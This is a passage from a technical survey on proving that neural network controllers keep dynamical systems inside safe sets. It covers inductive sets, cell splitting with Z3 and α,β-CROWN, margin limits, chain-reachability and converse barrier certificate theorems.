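Zhou and Tripakis use their counter to prove that, even when I is inductive, there may be no working bridge that mentions only the action. Such a bridge has to allow every action that the controller takes somewhere in I, so the strongest one allows exactly those actions. If the strongest one fails the second condition, all the others fail too. In the counter, the strongest bridge is "a is −1 or 1", which is too weak, as the first section explained. In the scalar example, it is "u lies between −0.5 and 0.5", and the second condition fails even with the added assumption that x is in S.

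If the bridge may mention both the state and the action, one always exists for an inductive set, namely "x is in I and u = π(x)". This choice is useless in practice because it puts the whole network back into the second condition. Zhou and Tripakis therefore cut I into cells and give each cell its own range of actions:

(x in cell 1 and u in range 1) or (x in cell 2 and u in range 2) or …

The auto_LiRPA library, the core of α,β-CROWN, computes a guaranteed range of actions for each cell. The first condition then holds automatically, so Z3 only has to check the second, one cell at a time.

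Splitting S at 0 is enough to make the check pass in the scalar example. On [0, 1] the action lies in [−0.5, 0], so the next state lies in [−0.5, 1]. On [−1, 0] the action lies in [0, 0.5], so the next state lies in [−1, 0.5]. Both intervals are inside S. The bounds still don't account for how the action depends on x within each cell, so the upper bound of 1 comes from pairing x = 1 with the action for x = 0. With cells of width w, the largest computed next state is 0.5 + 0.5w, which exceeds the true maximum of 0.5 by an amount proportional to w.

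### Splitting, with a test for real failures

The algorithm of Zhou and Tripakis decides where to cut as it goes along. It keeps a list of cells, which at first contains only I, and repeats the following steps:

1. Take a cell from the list and compute a range of actions for it.
2. Ask Z3 whether every next state that this cell and range allow lies in I. If so, add the pair to the bridge.
3. Otherwise, ask Z3 whether every such next state lies outside I. If so, stop and report that I is not inductive.
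4. Otherwise, cut the cell at the midpoint of every dimension and put the pieces on the list.

If the list becomes empty, I is inductive.

Step 3 is the test for real failures described in the first section. It is needed because a failed bridge doesn't prove a real failure, since a better bridge might exist. Without this step, the algorithm could keep cutting a non-inductive set forever. Even with it, the algorithm may never finish on some candidates. Whether it finishes depends largely on the margin, which the next section covers.

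*Control Invariant Sets for Neural Network Dynamical Systems and Recursive Feasibility* (2025) describes a similar way of sorting boxes when the plant is a neural network and the control input can be chosen freely. The method discards a box if no action can bring any of its states into the target set in one step, and accepts it if a single action brings all of them there.

### The maze experiments

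Zhou and Tripakis tested the algorithm on the task mentioned in the previous section, in which a network steers a point across a rectangle. The state is a position (x, y), the network outputs two numbers a and b, and the plant is

x⁺ = x + 0.1a
y⁺ = y + 0.1b

The point starts with x between 0.3 and 0.4 and y between 0.6 and 0.7, and should reach the square where both are between 0.8 and 0.9. The safe region is 0.22 ≤ x ≤ 0.98 and 0.54 ≤ y ≤ 0.98. The candidate set is 0.25 ≤ x ≤ 0.95 and 0.55 ≤ y ≤ 0.95.

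The nine ReLU controllers each have two layers, with 32 to 1,024 neurons per layer. For a second experiment, Zhou and Tripakis trained nine more controllers for a plant that multiplies every move by an unpredictable factor between 0.5 and 1. In the baseline, Z3 checked the whole one-step condition with a one-hour limit. Times are in seconds.

| Neurons per layer | Splits, fixed plant | Time with bridge | Time with Z3 alone | Splits, varying plant | Time with bridge | Time with Z3 alone |
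|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 12 | 0.73 | 51.59 | 14 | 0.83 | 39.73 |
| 40 | 13 | 0.70 | 113.69 | 13 | 0.66 | 296.61 |
| 48 | 10 | 0.52 | 410.14 | 8 | 0.42 | 3,002.20 |
| 56 | 8 | 0.42 | 1,203.76 | 9 | 0.46 | over 3,600 |
| 64 | 15 | 0.76 | over 3,600 | 12 | 0.61 | over 3,600 |
| 128 | 64 (not inductive) | 2.21 | over 3,600 | 28 | 1.43 | over 3,600 |
| 256 | 27 | 1.68 | over 3,600 | 23 | 1.18 | over 3,600 |
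| 512 | 60 | 3.04 | over 3,600 | 45 | 2.30 | over 3,600 |
| 1,024 | 38 | 1.94 | over 3,600 | 102 | 5.23 | over 3,600 |

With a bridge, every run finished within six seconds on a desktop computer. Z3 alone took more than 20 times as long on the fixed plant when the layers grew from 32 to 56 neurons.

The time with a bridge follows the number of splits more closely than the size of the network. On the fixed plant, the controller with 1,024 neurons per layer needed fewer splits than the one with 512. This makes sense because the number of splits depends on how the controller behaves near the edges of the candidate set. If a cell touches the right edge, x = 0.95, the analysis pairs that edge with every action in the cell's range, so the cell passes only if the controller never pushes right anywhere in it.

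Suppose a controller moves toward the goal by pushing right whenever x is below 0.8 and up whenever y is below 0.8. Cutting at midpoints gives right-hand pieces that start at x = 0.6, 0.775 and 0.8625. Only the last can pass, because the other two include states with x below 0.8, where the controller pushes right. Counting the top edge as well, this controller needs at least eight splits, the smallest number in the experiments.

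The candidate set failed to be inductive in only one case, the 128-neuron controller on the fixed plant. Judging by the query counts, the algorithm examined 160 cells in that case. It accepted 95, split 64, and found that the controller moves every state in the remaining cell out of the candidate set. Z3 alone did not detect this within an hour. The 128-neuron controller trained for the varying plant passed the check.

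These experiments have only two state variables, so splitting takes little computation. Cutting a cell at the midpoint of every dimension gives four pieces in two dimensions, but 4,096 in the twelve dimensions of a typical drone model.

### Finite-horizon tools on the same maze

Zhou and Tripakis also ran two reachability tools, NNV and JuliaReach, on the fixed plant for 50 steps. Both finished within seconds on every controller and verified safety in most cases. NNV could not verify the controllers with 40 and 512 neurons per layer, and JuliaReach could not verify those with 512 and 1,024. Their computed sets for these controllers extended beyond the safe region, although the one-step proof had shown that the system never leaves it.

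Zhou and Tripakis attribute these failures to over-approximation and call their own method exact, but it over-approximates too, because auto_LiRPA does not generally compute the tightest range of actions. Their method's advantages are that it bounds only one step, so errors do not build up across steps, and that it splits a cell again whenever the bound on that cell is too loose.

The comparison with JuliaReach is also slightly uneven. JuliaReach had no built-in support for discrete-time plants, so Zhou and Tripakis rewrote the maze as a continuous-time system. They also had to convert the networks to another file format, which changed the outputs by about one part in a million.

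### How current tools do the same check

The bridge worked around two limits of 2023 verifiers. Their specifications put separate conditions on the network's inputs and outputs, but x⁺ = x + 0.1a involves both. Zhou and Tripakis also tried appending the plant to the network as extra layers, but the verifiers typically did not support adding a network's input to its output.

They expected such limits to ease, and for this plant the limits have eased. The first α,β-CROWN code example in Li and colleagues' 2026 tutorial bounds x + 0.1·π(x), which is the maze's update with one state variable. The tool bounds the plant and the controller as one function, with linear bounds that keep x as a variable. An unpredictable plant no longer needs a separate solver, because the user can add the unknown quantity as another input with its own range. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification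 in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) adds that some recent verifiers accept polynomial conditions, while most still take only intervals or linear constraints.

α,β-CROWN splits a cell along one dimension at a time, whereas earlier methods split every dimension at once. It can cut the cell's longest side, or the side with the largest product of length and slope of the current linear bound. If the bound is 3x₁ + 0.1x₂ on a cell of width 1 in x₁ and 4 in x₂, the second rule cuts x₁, because the bound varies by 3 along x₁ and by only 0.4 along x₂. A GPU can bound tens of thousands of cells at once.

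*Vancomycert* (2026) describes a method called VerSAILLE, which first uses a theorem prover to establish a control envelope for the plant. The envelope specifies safe actions for each state. It then becomes a specification for the network alone, and any network that meets it is safe for unlimited time. The envelope serves the same purpose as the bridge, but it comes from a proof about the plant rather than from bounds on one particular controller, so it still applies after retraining. The first demonstrations concerned collision avoidance for aircraft.

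When a controller has memory, the set has to cover the network's stored values as well as the plant's state. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025) covers this case and notes that finding inductive sets is not straightforward in practice. One of its searches starts from the set of all possible states and stored values.

Most automatic tools still work on a fixed number of steps. *Closing the Loop* (2026), for example, applies splitting to nonlinear plants with neural controllers, but makes the number of steps part of the problem's definition. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, compare four such tools on twelve tasks with finite time limits, none of which requires an inductive set. Every control period still requires bounds on the network and the plant together, so the results show how well current tools compute these bounds, although errors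 also compound over several periods.

One task involves a drone with twelve state variables and a controller with three layers of 64 neurons. Six of the variables start anywhere between −0.4 and 0.4. CROWN-Reach, which is related to α,β-CROWN, cut the starting set into 1,024 pieces and needed about 58 minutes. Another tool, CORA, verified the task in 33 seconds. Simulations suggested that the controller was correct, but JuliaReach could verify it only with a starting range 100 times narrower.

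On another task, a cart on a spring with a ReLU controller, CROWN-Reach used 12 pieces and took 3 seconds, CORA took 9 seconds, and JuliaReach used 240 pieces and took 66 seconds. How a tool represents sets and tracks dependencies can therefore matter a great deal, even with the same controller and plant.

No tool solved the spacecraft docking task, in which the speed limit depends on the distance to the target. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the nonlinear safety condition, since the plant and the controller are fairly simple. The four tools verified almost the same tasks as in 2025, and the main change was that JuliaReach became faster. No controller in the competition has more than a thousand neurons.

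How a controller is trained also affects how much splitting is needed to verify it. In a navigation task where a robot has to avoid an obstacle and reach a goal, one controller was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and another was trained on whole sets of states at a time instead of single points. CROWN-Reach needed 640 pieces and 135 seconds for the first, but 25 pieces and 22 seconds for the second. CORA needed 412 seconds for the first and 2 seconds for the second.

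## Margin at the boundary and the limits of refinement

The margin between F(S) and the outside of S determines how many cells a proof needs and whether splitting ends. In the maze experiments, at most 102 splits settled each candidate set.

### Why a positive margin is enough

Suppose a verifier cuts S into cells of width h, and the computed set F̂(C) for each cell C extends at most e(h) beyond the true image F(C). Suppose also that e(h) goes to 0 as h does. If F(S) stays at least a distance m > 0 from the outside of S, then every cell passes the check once e(h) is below m.

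To prove this, take any point y in F̂(C). Some point z of F(C) lies within e(h) of y. Since z belongs to F(S), every state outside S is at least m away from z. But y is closer to z than m, so y lies in S. If S contains its own edges, as the boxes here do, then e(h) = m is enough too. (If y were outside S at a distance of exactly m from z, some points slightly nearer to z would also be outside.)

The scalar example from the previous section fits this rule. The margin was 0.5 and the error on a cell of width h was 0.5h, so cells of width 1 are small enough. Splitting at 0 gives two cells of this width, which is why the check passed after the split.

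Even crude interval bounds meet the condition that e(h) goes to 0. In interval arithmetic, each layer multiplies the width of a cell by at most the layer's largest row sum of absolute weights. The computed range of actions is therefore at most L·h wide, where L is the product of these row sums, and the error cannot exceed that width. Three layers with row sums of 10 give L = 1,000, so the cells may have to be tiny. Linear bounds are usually much tighter. On a cell where no ReLU switches between on and off, they are exact for the network, and their error on a smooth plant falls with the square of h.

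For a closed and bounded set S, this leaves three possibilities:

- Some state steps out of S. Its next state then lies at a positive distance from S, so the bounds on a small enough cell around the state lie wholly outside. The splitting algorithm of Zhou and Tripakis detects this, provided that it gets to every cell eventually.
- F(S) stays clear of the boundary. The margin is positive, and splitting ends with a proof.
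- F(S) stays in S but touches the boundary. The margin is zero, and the algorithm may run forever.

The proof can still succeed in the last case if the bounds happen to be exact where the image touches the boundary.

### How many cells a proof needs

If a box has width 2 in every dimension, the margin is 0.1 and the error is 2h for cells of width h, the cells may be at most 0.05 wide. A uniform grid then has 40 cells along each side and 40ⁿ in n dimensions. That is 1,600 cells in two dimensions, 2.56 million in four and about 1.7 × 10¹⁹ in twelve. A machine that bounded a million cells per second would need about half a million years for the twelve-dimensional grid. In general, a box of width w with margin m and error Lh needs (wL/m)ⁿ cells, so halving the margin multiplies the count by 2ⁿ.

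If the error were 2h² instead, cells of width 0.22 would be enough, and the grid would have 9 cells per side, or 6,561 cells in four dimensions. The order of the error in h can therefore matter more than its size.

Adaptive splitting needs fewer cells where the image stays far from the boundary. Suppose F(x) = 0.9x on the box [−1, 1]ⁿ, which has the margin of 0.1 assumed above, and the computed set for a cell of width h extends 2h beyond the cell's true image. An algorithm that halves a failing cell in every dimension ends up with cells of width 0.25 near the centre, then 0.125, 0.0625 and, along the outer edge, 0.03125.

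| Dimensions | Uniform grid, 40 per side | Uniform grid made by halving, 64 per side | Adaptive halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 64 | 18 |
| 2 | 1,600 | 4,096 | 916 |
| 3 | 64,000 | 262,144 | 60,600 |
| 4 | 2,560,000 | 16,777,216 | 4,312,336 |

In four dimensions, adaptive halving needs more cells than the best uniform grid because it goes from a width of 0.0625 to 0.03125, skipping the ideal width of 0.05, and 89% of the cells end up in the outermost layer. A box in many dimensions has most of its volume near its boundary, so as the dimension grows, there is less interior where larger cells can reduce the total.

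The savings also depend on how much of the image comes close to the edge. In this example it comes close along every face, so the number of cells grows roughly like 1/mⁿ⁻¹ as the margin m shrinks, compared with 1/mⁿ for a uniform grid. If the image came close only near a single point, the count would grow only like log(1/m).

Cutting one dimension at a time can save much more. In this example each coordinate's next value depends only on its current value, so a verifier needs 40 slabs per coordinate, or 480 in twelve dimensions, if it checks the coordinates separately and its error depends only on the width in the direction being checked. Real networks mix their inputs, but often some inputs barely affect a given output. Rules for choosing which side to cut, such as those in α,β-CROWN, take advantage of this.

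### When the margin is zero

If the rotating example has no contraction, each step turns the point by 45 degrees and leaves its distance from the origin unchanged. The unit disc S is inductive because F maps it exactly onto itself, but F(S) touches the boundary everywhere, so the margin is zero.

Suppose the verifier's computed set always includes everything within ε of the true image, for some fixed ε > 0. The computed image of the disc then contains the disc of radius 1 + ε, so the check fails. No other bounded set passes either, however small ε is. If the farthest point of a closed and bounded set is at distance r from the origin, the rotation keeps that point at distance r, and the computed image extends to distance r + ε, outside the set.

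The failure reflects a real weakness of the system. The rotation matrix has entries of size 1/√2, which no computer stores exactly. If the network's weights use 0.7071 for this number, each step shrinks distances slightly and the disc is inductive with a tiny margin. If they use 0.7072, each step increases the distance by about 0.013%, and a point that starts at distance 0.99 leaves the unit disc on step 77.

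Contraction gives the proof some room. If each step multiplies distances by ρ < 1, the computed image of a disc of radius r has radius ρr + ε. The disc passes if ρr + ε ≤ r, which means

r ≥ ε/(1 − ρ).

For ρ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, every disc of radius 0.1 or more passes. For ρ = 0.999 and the same error, the smallest disc that passes has radius 10. If the safe set is the unit disc, the proof is impossible until the error falls to 0.001. Using another shape does not remove this limit, because by the farthest-point argument every certified set must contain a state at least ε/(1 − ρ) from the origin.

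The unit disc has margin 1 − ρ, so splitting also needs many cells when contraction is slow. With an error of 2h and ρ = 0.999, the cells must be 0.0005 wide, so covering the square around the disc takes 16 million of them.

A shorter sampling period also shrinks the margin, because the state moves less in each step. In the maze, x⁺ = x + 0.1a, so at the right edge the margin is at most 0.1 times the strength with which the controller pushes left. Steps ten times shorter would make the margin ten times smaller, but the error from bounding the action would shrink by the same factor, so the number of cells need not grow. Rounding error and solver tolerances do not shrink with the step, so they can become the limiting factor.

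### The largest inductive set is the hardest to certify

Designers usually want the largest set of starting states that they can prove safe. Let M be the largest inductive subset of S, which consists of all states from which the system never leaves S. If S is closed and bounded and F is continuous, as it is for a ReLU network controlling a plant with continuous dynamics, then M is also closed.

Suppose that M has an edge inside S, meaning that some state x in M is the limit of states x₁, x₂, … that belong to S but not to M. None of the next states F(x₁), F(x₂), … can be in M, because if F(xₙ) were in M, the system would stay in S forever after starting at xₙ, and xₙ would belong to M. By continuity, these next states approach F(x), which is in M. F(x) is therefore on the boundary of M, and the margin of M is zero.

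The exception is a set M with no such edge inside S, meaning that M is relatively open in S. If S is a box or any other connected set, the only such sets are S itself and the empty set. So if a box is not inductive, its largest inductive subset either is empty or has no margin.

In the rotating example with ρ = 0.9, M is the octagon that remains after cutting the corners off the square along the lines x₁ ± x₂ = ±1.57. The state (1, 0.57) lies on one of these cuts, and its next state, (0.27, 1), lies on the top edge. If the system starts slightly higher, at (1, 0.58), it leaves the square. Cutting the corners a little deeper, as in the section on strengthening, gives a smaller octagon with a positive margin.

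An automatic search that keeps enlarging its certified set runs into the same problem. As the set approaches M, the margin approaches zero, and each further gain takes many more cells than the last. *On the Computability of Reachable and Invariant Sets* (Collins, 2005) proves a general version of this limit. A program that has access to the system only through ever better approximations can enclose M from outside with arbitrary precision, but in general it cannot fill M from inside. It can fill only the union of all the sets that F maps into their own interiors. This union is the whole interior of the octagon for the shrinking rotation, but it is empty for the pure rotation on the unit disc, even though M is the whole disc.

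### Exact solvers and numerical tolerance

Exact solvers avoid the problem in some cases. If the plant is linear, the controller is a ReLU network and S is a polyhedron, then F is linear on each of finitely many pieces of S. A solver that uses exact fractions can check each piece and decide whether F(S) ⊆ S, even when the margin is zero. For example, it can prove that a quarter turn maps the square [−1, 1]² into itself.

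Algebra can do the same for some curved sets. The pure rotation keeps the disc invariant because (x₁ − x₂)²/2 + (x₁ + x₂)²/2 equals x₁² + x₂², and a symbolic tool can verify that identity without computing any numbers. Collins qualifies his theorem in the same way, noting that an exact description of the system, such as polynomials with rational coefficients, may allow an exact answer, but that such methods apply only to a severely restricted class of systems. Computing time is another obstacle, because the number of linear pieces can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

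Many fast solvers use floating-point numbers and treat a constraint as satisfied if the violation is below a tolerance, often around 10⁻⁶. Such a tolerance would be harmless in a proof about one step, but it is dangerous in an induction proof, which applies the one-step result without limit. For example, if F(x) = 1.0000001x and S = [−1, 1], the largest next state is 1.0000001, so a solver with that tolerance reports that F(S) fits inside S. But a trajectory that starts at 0.5 leaves S after about 6.9 million steps, which takes eight days at ten steps per second.

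Tightening the condition by the solver's tolerance before checking it prevents solver error from proving a false statement, though a true one may still fail. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, the next state must lie inside S by at least 10⁻⁶, so the proof again requires a positive margin.

Some solvers for nonlinear arithmetic build in this one-sided guarantee. For a chosen δ > 0, they report either that the condition is true or that it becomes false if every inequality is tightened by δ. A "true" result is always correct. If the condition holds with more slack than δ, the solver must return "true". If it holds with less slack, the solver may return either result.

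### The set that finer bounds converge to

Shrinking the error does not always make the computed set converge to the reachable set. Collins illustrates this with a one-dimensional system,

F(x) = c + x + x² − 9x⁴,

started at x = −0.25, where c is a small constant. If c = 0, the state creeps up towards 0 and never passes it. If c is positive, however small, the state gets past 0 and continues to about 1/3. With c = 0.0001 the passage takes roughly 300 steps. A verifier that knows c only to within some error, and finds that c may be 0, cannot exclude a slightly positive value. Its computed set has to extend to 1/3 at every level of precision.

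Collins describes the limit using ε-chains, a notion from the mathematician Charles Conley. An ε-chain is a trajectory in which the state is perturbed by up to ε after every step. The chain-reachable set contains the states that ε-chains from X0 can reach for every ε > 0. With c = 0, the reachable states in the example stay below 0, but the chain-reachable set extends to 1/3.

If a set containing X0 passes the one-step check of a verifier whose computed sets include everything within ε of the true image, then by induction it contains every ε-chain from X0, and therefore the chain-reachable set. So a proof with a positive margin exists only if the chain-reachable set lies inside S. Collins also proves that if the chain-reachable set is bounded, it is the intersection of all open sets U that contain X0 and whose closure F maps into U, which means that F sends even the boundary points of U strictly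 inside it.

In the pure rotation, a point that starts at distance 0.5 cycles through eight positions. Its chain-reachable set is the whole plane, because nudges of any fixed size, however small, can add up to carry it anywhere. With contraction by 0.9, each nudge shrinks by a tenth per step, so an ε-chain stays within ε/(1 − 0.9) = 10ε of a true trajectory. This gap vanishes as ε goes to 0, so the chain-reachable set is the reachable set with its limit points.

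Collins's main theorem is that any outer approximation computed from approximate knowledge of F and X0 must contain the chain-reachable set. A program can therefore compute the reachable set to any desired accuracy exactly when the closure of the reachable set (the set together with its limit points) equals the chain-reachable set. He calls such a reachable set robust.

Most systems don't have this property from every possible start. *A Necessary Condition on Chain Reachable Robustness of Dynamical Systems* (2020) shows that on a connected and compact state space, a system that does has no unstable fixed points and no unstable cycles. An unstable fixed point violates the property because a system that starts exactly on it never moves, but may travel far away after the smallest nudge. For example, a vehicle that turns north by the shorter way, at a rate that varies smoothly with its heading,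 has an unstable fixed point at due south. If it starts facing exactly south, it faces south forever, but its chain-reachable set contains every heading.

A verifier needs much less than this, since it only has to handle the given X0. If X0 contains an interval of headings around south, the vehicle does turn through the headings in between, and the extra states in the computed set are no longer spurious.

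### Robustly safe systems have a certificate

A system is δ-robustly safe if every δ-chain from X0 stays in S, meaning that it remains safe even when disturbances move its state by up to δ after each step. In discrete time, this holds exactly when the system has an inductive set with margin δ, which is a set R that contains X0, lies in S, and contains every point within δ of F(R). If the system is δ-robustly safe, the set of all states that δ-chains from X0 can reach is such a set. Conversely, no δ-chain that starts in such a set can leave it.

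The set R may have a complicated shape, but a verifier can cover it with boxes. It cuts X0 into pieces of width at most h and the surrounding space into cells of width h. It then bounds the next states of every piece of X0, marks each cell that the bounds touch, and does the same for each newly marked cell. It stops when there are no new cells to mark or when a marked cell contains states outside S. The procedure always ends because S is bounded, so there are finitely many cells to mark.

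If no new cells turn up and every marked cell lies inside S, then X0 and the marked cells together form an inductive set inside S, so the system is safe forever. If a marked cell extends outside S, the marks can be traced back to X0. Each bound lies within e(h) of a true next state, and two points in one cell are at most h apart, so the trace gives a sequence of states that starts in X0, leaves S, and deviates from the true dynamics by at most e(h) + h at each step. The system is then not robustly safe against perturbations of that size. So every robustly safe system can be proved safe once the cells are small enough.

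This narrows the cases where the earlier undecidability results apply. For a bounded S, simulation eventually detects an unsafe system, and the marking procedure eventually certifies a robustly safe one. Both methods can fail only on systems that are safe but not robustly safe. The result does not bound computing time, and the number of cells still grows exponentially with the dimension.

#### Converse theorems for barrier certificates

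Control theorists have asked the same question about barrier certificates, mostly in continuous time, where the plant follows a differential equation dx/dt = f(x). A barrier certificate is a function B that is at most 0 on the initial states, is positive on the unsafe states, and never goes from B ≤ 0 to B > 0 as the system evolves. If such a function exists, the system is safe. A converse theorem is the reverse result, that a safe system has a barrier certificate.

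Prajna and Rantzer (2005), in *On the Necessity of Barrier Certificates*, begin with a system of four states and the transitions 1 → 2, 2 → 3 and 2 → 4, where 1 is the initial state and 4 is unsafe. A barrier certificate assigns a number to each state so that no transition increases it and state 4 gets a higher number than state 1. Finding such numbers is a linear program. Its dual, a companion linear program, is to find a flow from state 1 to state 4. By duality, if no certificate exists, such a flow does, and it traces an unsafe path, here 1 → 2 → 4. If the last transition ran from 4 to 2 instead, there would be a certificate.

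Their theorem extends this argument to differential equations under the extra condition that some smooth function strictly decreases along every trajectory in the region of interest. The region therefore cannot contain a resting point, though Prajna and Rantzer show how to remove a neighbourhood of one in many cases.

Ratschan (2017), in *Converse Theorems for Safety and Barrier Certificates*, replaced this condition with robustness. He calls a system robustly safe if it stays safe when the derivative may deviate from f(x) by up to some ε > 0 at every moment. A robustly safe system has a barrier certificate if the safe region is bounded and the closures of the initial and unsafe sets are disjoint. He constructs the certificate from the time a trajectory takes to reach the boundary of the robustly reachable set. He uses robustness to show that this time varies continuously with the state,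 and then smooths it.

He also proved that a long enough finite run of a robustly safe system can be used to build an inductive set, although a finite run alone proves nothing about later times. For some time t, the states the system can reach by t under disturbances of size ε, together with those it can reach shortly afterwards under disturbances of size ε/2, form a set that it cannot leave under disturbances of size ε/2.

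Liu (2020), in *Converse Barrier Functions via Lyapunov Functions*, obtained the result by a different route that also covers discrete time. The closure of the robustly reachable set R attracts nearby trajectories, and a Lyapunov function, which measures this attraction, yields the barrier. In discrete time, nearby states enter R in a single step. Suppose that a state y lies at distance r from a state x in R, that F stretches distances by at most a factor L, and that the disturbance is now at most δ′ < δ. The next state from y then lies within Lr + δ′ of F(x). If r is at most (δ − δ′)/L, this distance is at most δ, so the next state is in R.

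Liu concludes that a δ-robustly safe system has, for every δ′ below δ, a barrier that withstands disturbances of size δ′. This requires that the closure of R not touch the closure of the unsafe set, and that either R be bounded or F have a global limit on how much it stretches distances. Liu found that Ratschan's proof appears to use the first condition without stating it. A robustly safe system can violate that condition. For example, if the system dx/dt = −x starts between −0.1 and 0.1 with disturbances of up to 0.2, its state can get arbitrarily close to 0.2 but never reaches it. If the unsafe states begin exactly at 0.2, the system is robustly safe at this disturbance level, yet the closure of its reachable set touches the unsafe set. At any smaller disturbance level, the closure does not touch the unsafe set.

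In *A Converse Robust-Safety Theorem for Differential Inclusions*, Maghenem and Ghanbarpour (2022) prove that a system that can move in several directions from the same state is robustly safe if and only if it has a barrier certificate.

The converse can fail without robustness. Maghenem and Sanfelice, in *On the Converse Safety Problem for Differential Inclusions*, construct a safe system with smooth dynamics that has no continuous barrier function of the state alone. Under mild conditions, safe systems do have barrier functions that also depend on time. Robustness is also not always necessary. *Converse Theorems for Certificates of Safety and Stability* (2024) gives an example of a system that is not robustly safe but still meets the paper's conditions for a barrier function of a somewhat different kind.

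#### Induction rules that tolerate numerical error

A barrier condition that barely holds is as fragile as a set with zero margin. Liu notes that one widely used version, which requires only that B not increase where B = 0, is unsound. For example, if dx/dt = 1 and B = x³, the rate of change of B at x = 0 is 3x² = 0, so the condition holds, but the state still crosses from B < 0 to B > 0. The condition must require that B strictly decreases where B = 0, and a solver with any numerical error cannot distinguish a tiny decrease from none.

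A numerically robust induction rule uses two surfaces, B = −ε and B = 0, instead of one. All initial states must satisfy B ≤ −ε, and wherever B = −ε, B must decrease at a rate of at least some γ > 0. No trajectory can then cross the inner surface outward, so none gets near B = 0. Because every inequality has slack, a solver with a small enough δ always confirms such a certificate when the region is bounded and the functions are continuous, and the answer "true" remains a valid proof. The exact rule has neither the minimum rate γ nor the gap between the surfaces.

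#### Proofs for a plant that starts at the edge

Differential dynamic logic is a logic for programs that mix computer steps with differential equations. Platzer and Qian (2026), in *Differential Equation Inductive Robustness Axiomatization*, proved it complete for robust safety over a bounded time, for polynomial differential equations and bounded sets described by polynomial inequalities. Completeness means that every true statement of this kind has a proof in the logic, and an algorithm can find that proof. For any given disturbance level, another algorithm either proves the system robustly safe or correctly reports that it is not safe under that disturbance.

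An inductive step covers only one sampling period, so bounded time is the right setting for it. The plant may start that period on the edge of the set, at zero distance from the unsafe states. Platzer and Qian give the example of a cart that must stay between −2 and 2. Every half time unit, a controller sets its velocity to −1 if its position is 1 or more, to 1 if it is −1 or less, and otherwise to any value from −1 to 1. At the end of each period the cart is within 1.5 of the centre, so the set has a margin of 0.5 when the step is treated as discrete. But a cart that starts at −2 begins the period on the edge, so any method that requires a positive distance from the unsafe states throughout the period rejects this step.

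Platzer and Qian call a system robustly safe if its initial states are safe and every later state, up to the end of the period, lies in the interior of the safe set. Their proof handles a short initial stretch symbolically, using polynomial approximations of the trajectory, and the rest with numerical bounds. Their definition is weaker than Ratschan's. For example, a cart starts at rest at position 0 with acceleration 1 and must not go below 0. A constant backward error in its velocity, however small, pushes it below 0 at the start, so it is not robustly safe in Ratschan's sense. It meets Platzer and Qian's definition, though, and tolerates an error that grows from zero, such as a quarter of the elapsed time.

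The one-step problem for a ReLU controller with a polynomial plant has the form this theorem requires. The combined state is x together with the action u, which stays fixed during the period. Finitely many linear formulas describe the starting states, which satisfy x ∈ S and u = π(x). A proof exists if every trajectory from S moves into the interior immediately and stays there until the next reading. However, the formula for u = π(x) can be enormous for a large network, and the theorem gives no practical limit on the time needed to find the proof.

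*Complete Robust Hybrid Systems Reachability* (Abou El Wafa and Platzer, 2026) covers the opposite kind of statement, that a system can reach certain states. It restricts the logic to strict inequalities in claims and non-strict ones in assumptions, so every true claim is robust. Its completeness theorem has no time limit and allows any number of loop repetitions. For a control loop, this means that if some starting state leads robustly into the unsafe region, there is a proof of that too, however many steps the violation takes.

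## Learned controllers near the boundary of the set

The margin of S and the slope of F near the edge of S both depend on the controller. When the sampling period is short, the state moves little in each step, so only states close to the edge can leave S, and whether the check passes depends on the network's outputs there. Several features of training make irregular outputs likely near the edge. Researchers have measured some of these features, but mostly along typical trajectories, which may stay far from the edge.

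### Leaving the set versus being steep

Take the plant x⁺ = x + u on S = [−1, 1] again, with the controller

u = −0.5x + 12·ReLU(x − 0.95).

Up to x = 0.95, this controller halves the state in every step. Above 0.95, the extra neuron switches on and pushes the state outward, so F(x) = 12.5x − 11.4. This gives F(1) = 1.1, and every state above 0.992 leaves S in one step. These counterexamples are real, but they cover only 0.4% of S, so a test with 100 random starting states would miss them about two times out of three.

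The smaller set [−0.99, 0.99] is inductive, because F maps it to [−0.495, 0.975]. The fault never affects a system that starts in that set.

With 8 in place of 12, F(1) is 0.9. S is inductive with margin 0.1, but F still has slope 8.5 between 0.95 and 1. Under the error model e(h) = Lh with L = 8.5, cells can be at most 0.1/8.5 ≈ 0.012 wide, so a uniform grid needs 170 of them. Without the extra neuron, two cells were enough. Well-placed cuts reduce the 170 cells to five, because only the steep strip needs narrow cells. In four dimensions, if the controller had such a strip along one face of a box and the error depended on a cell's width in every direction, the outermost layer alone would need 170³, or about 4.9 million, cells.

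The error model describes a verifier that knows only how steep F can be. Linear bounds handle this particular controller without any splitting. The upper line for ReLU(x − 0.95) is exact at x = 1, where F is largest, so the computed set is [−0.5, 0.9]. Linear bounds lose precision when several ReLUs switch inside one cell and their effects cancel, as in

u = −0.5x + 8·ReLU(x − 0.9) − 16·ReLU(x − 0.95).

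The two neurons add a spike of height 0.4 with its tip at x = 0.95. The largest next state is 0.875, so S has a margin of 0.125. But on the whole of S, the best upper limit from linear bounds is 1.255, even if the verifier treats the term −0.5x as exact. Halving the cell next to the edge four times lowers the limit to 1.235, 1.195, 1.115 and 0.955. The check passes on the last of these cells, [0.875, 1]. A large network can have many such pairs of neurons.

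### Why irregular outputs are likely at the edge

A controller that learns by trial and error trains on the states its own trajectories visit. As it gets better at avoiding the limits, it visits fewer states near them, so training has less influence on its outputs there. This explanation is plausible but isn't based on measurements.

The training objective does not rule out unsafe outputs either. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that standard reinforcement learning mainly optimises performance and does not guarantee that the controller meets safety constraints during training or afterwards. In simulations from *Robust Action Governor for Uncertain Piecewise Affine Systems with Non-convex Constraints* (2022), a learned controller drove a moving mass out of its safe set.

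Learned controllers can also behave well outside the region where they have a guarantee. *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (2025) tested a trained controller on starting regions larger than the guaranteed one. For each enlarged region, all 1,000 simulated runs stayed in the safe sets and reached the target. From one state outside the guaranteed region, an optimisation-based controller found no valid action, but the network steered the system to the target.

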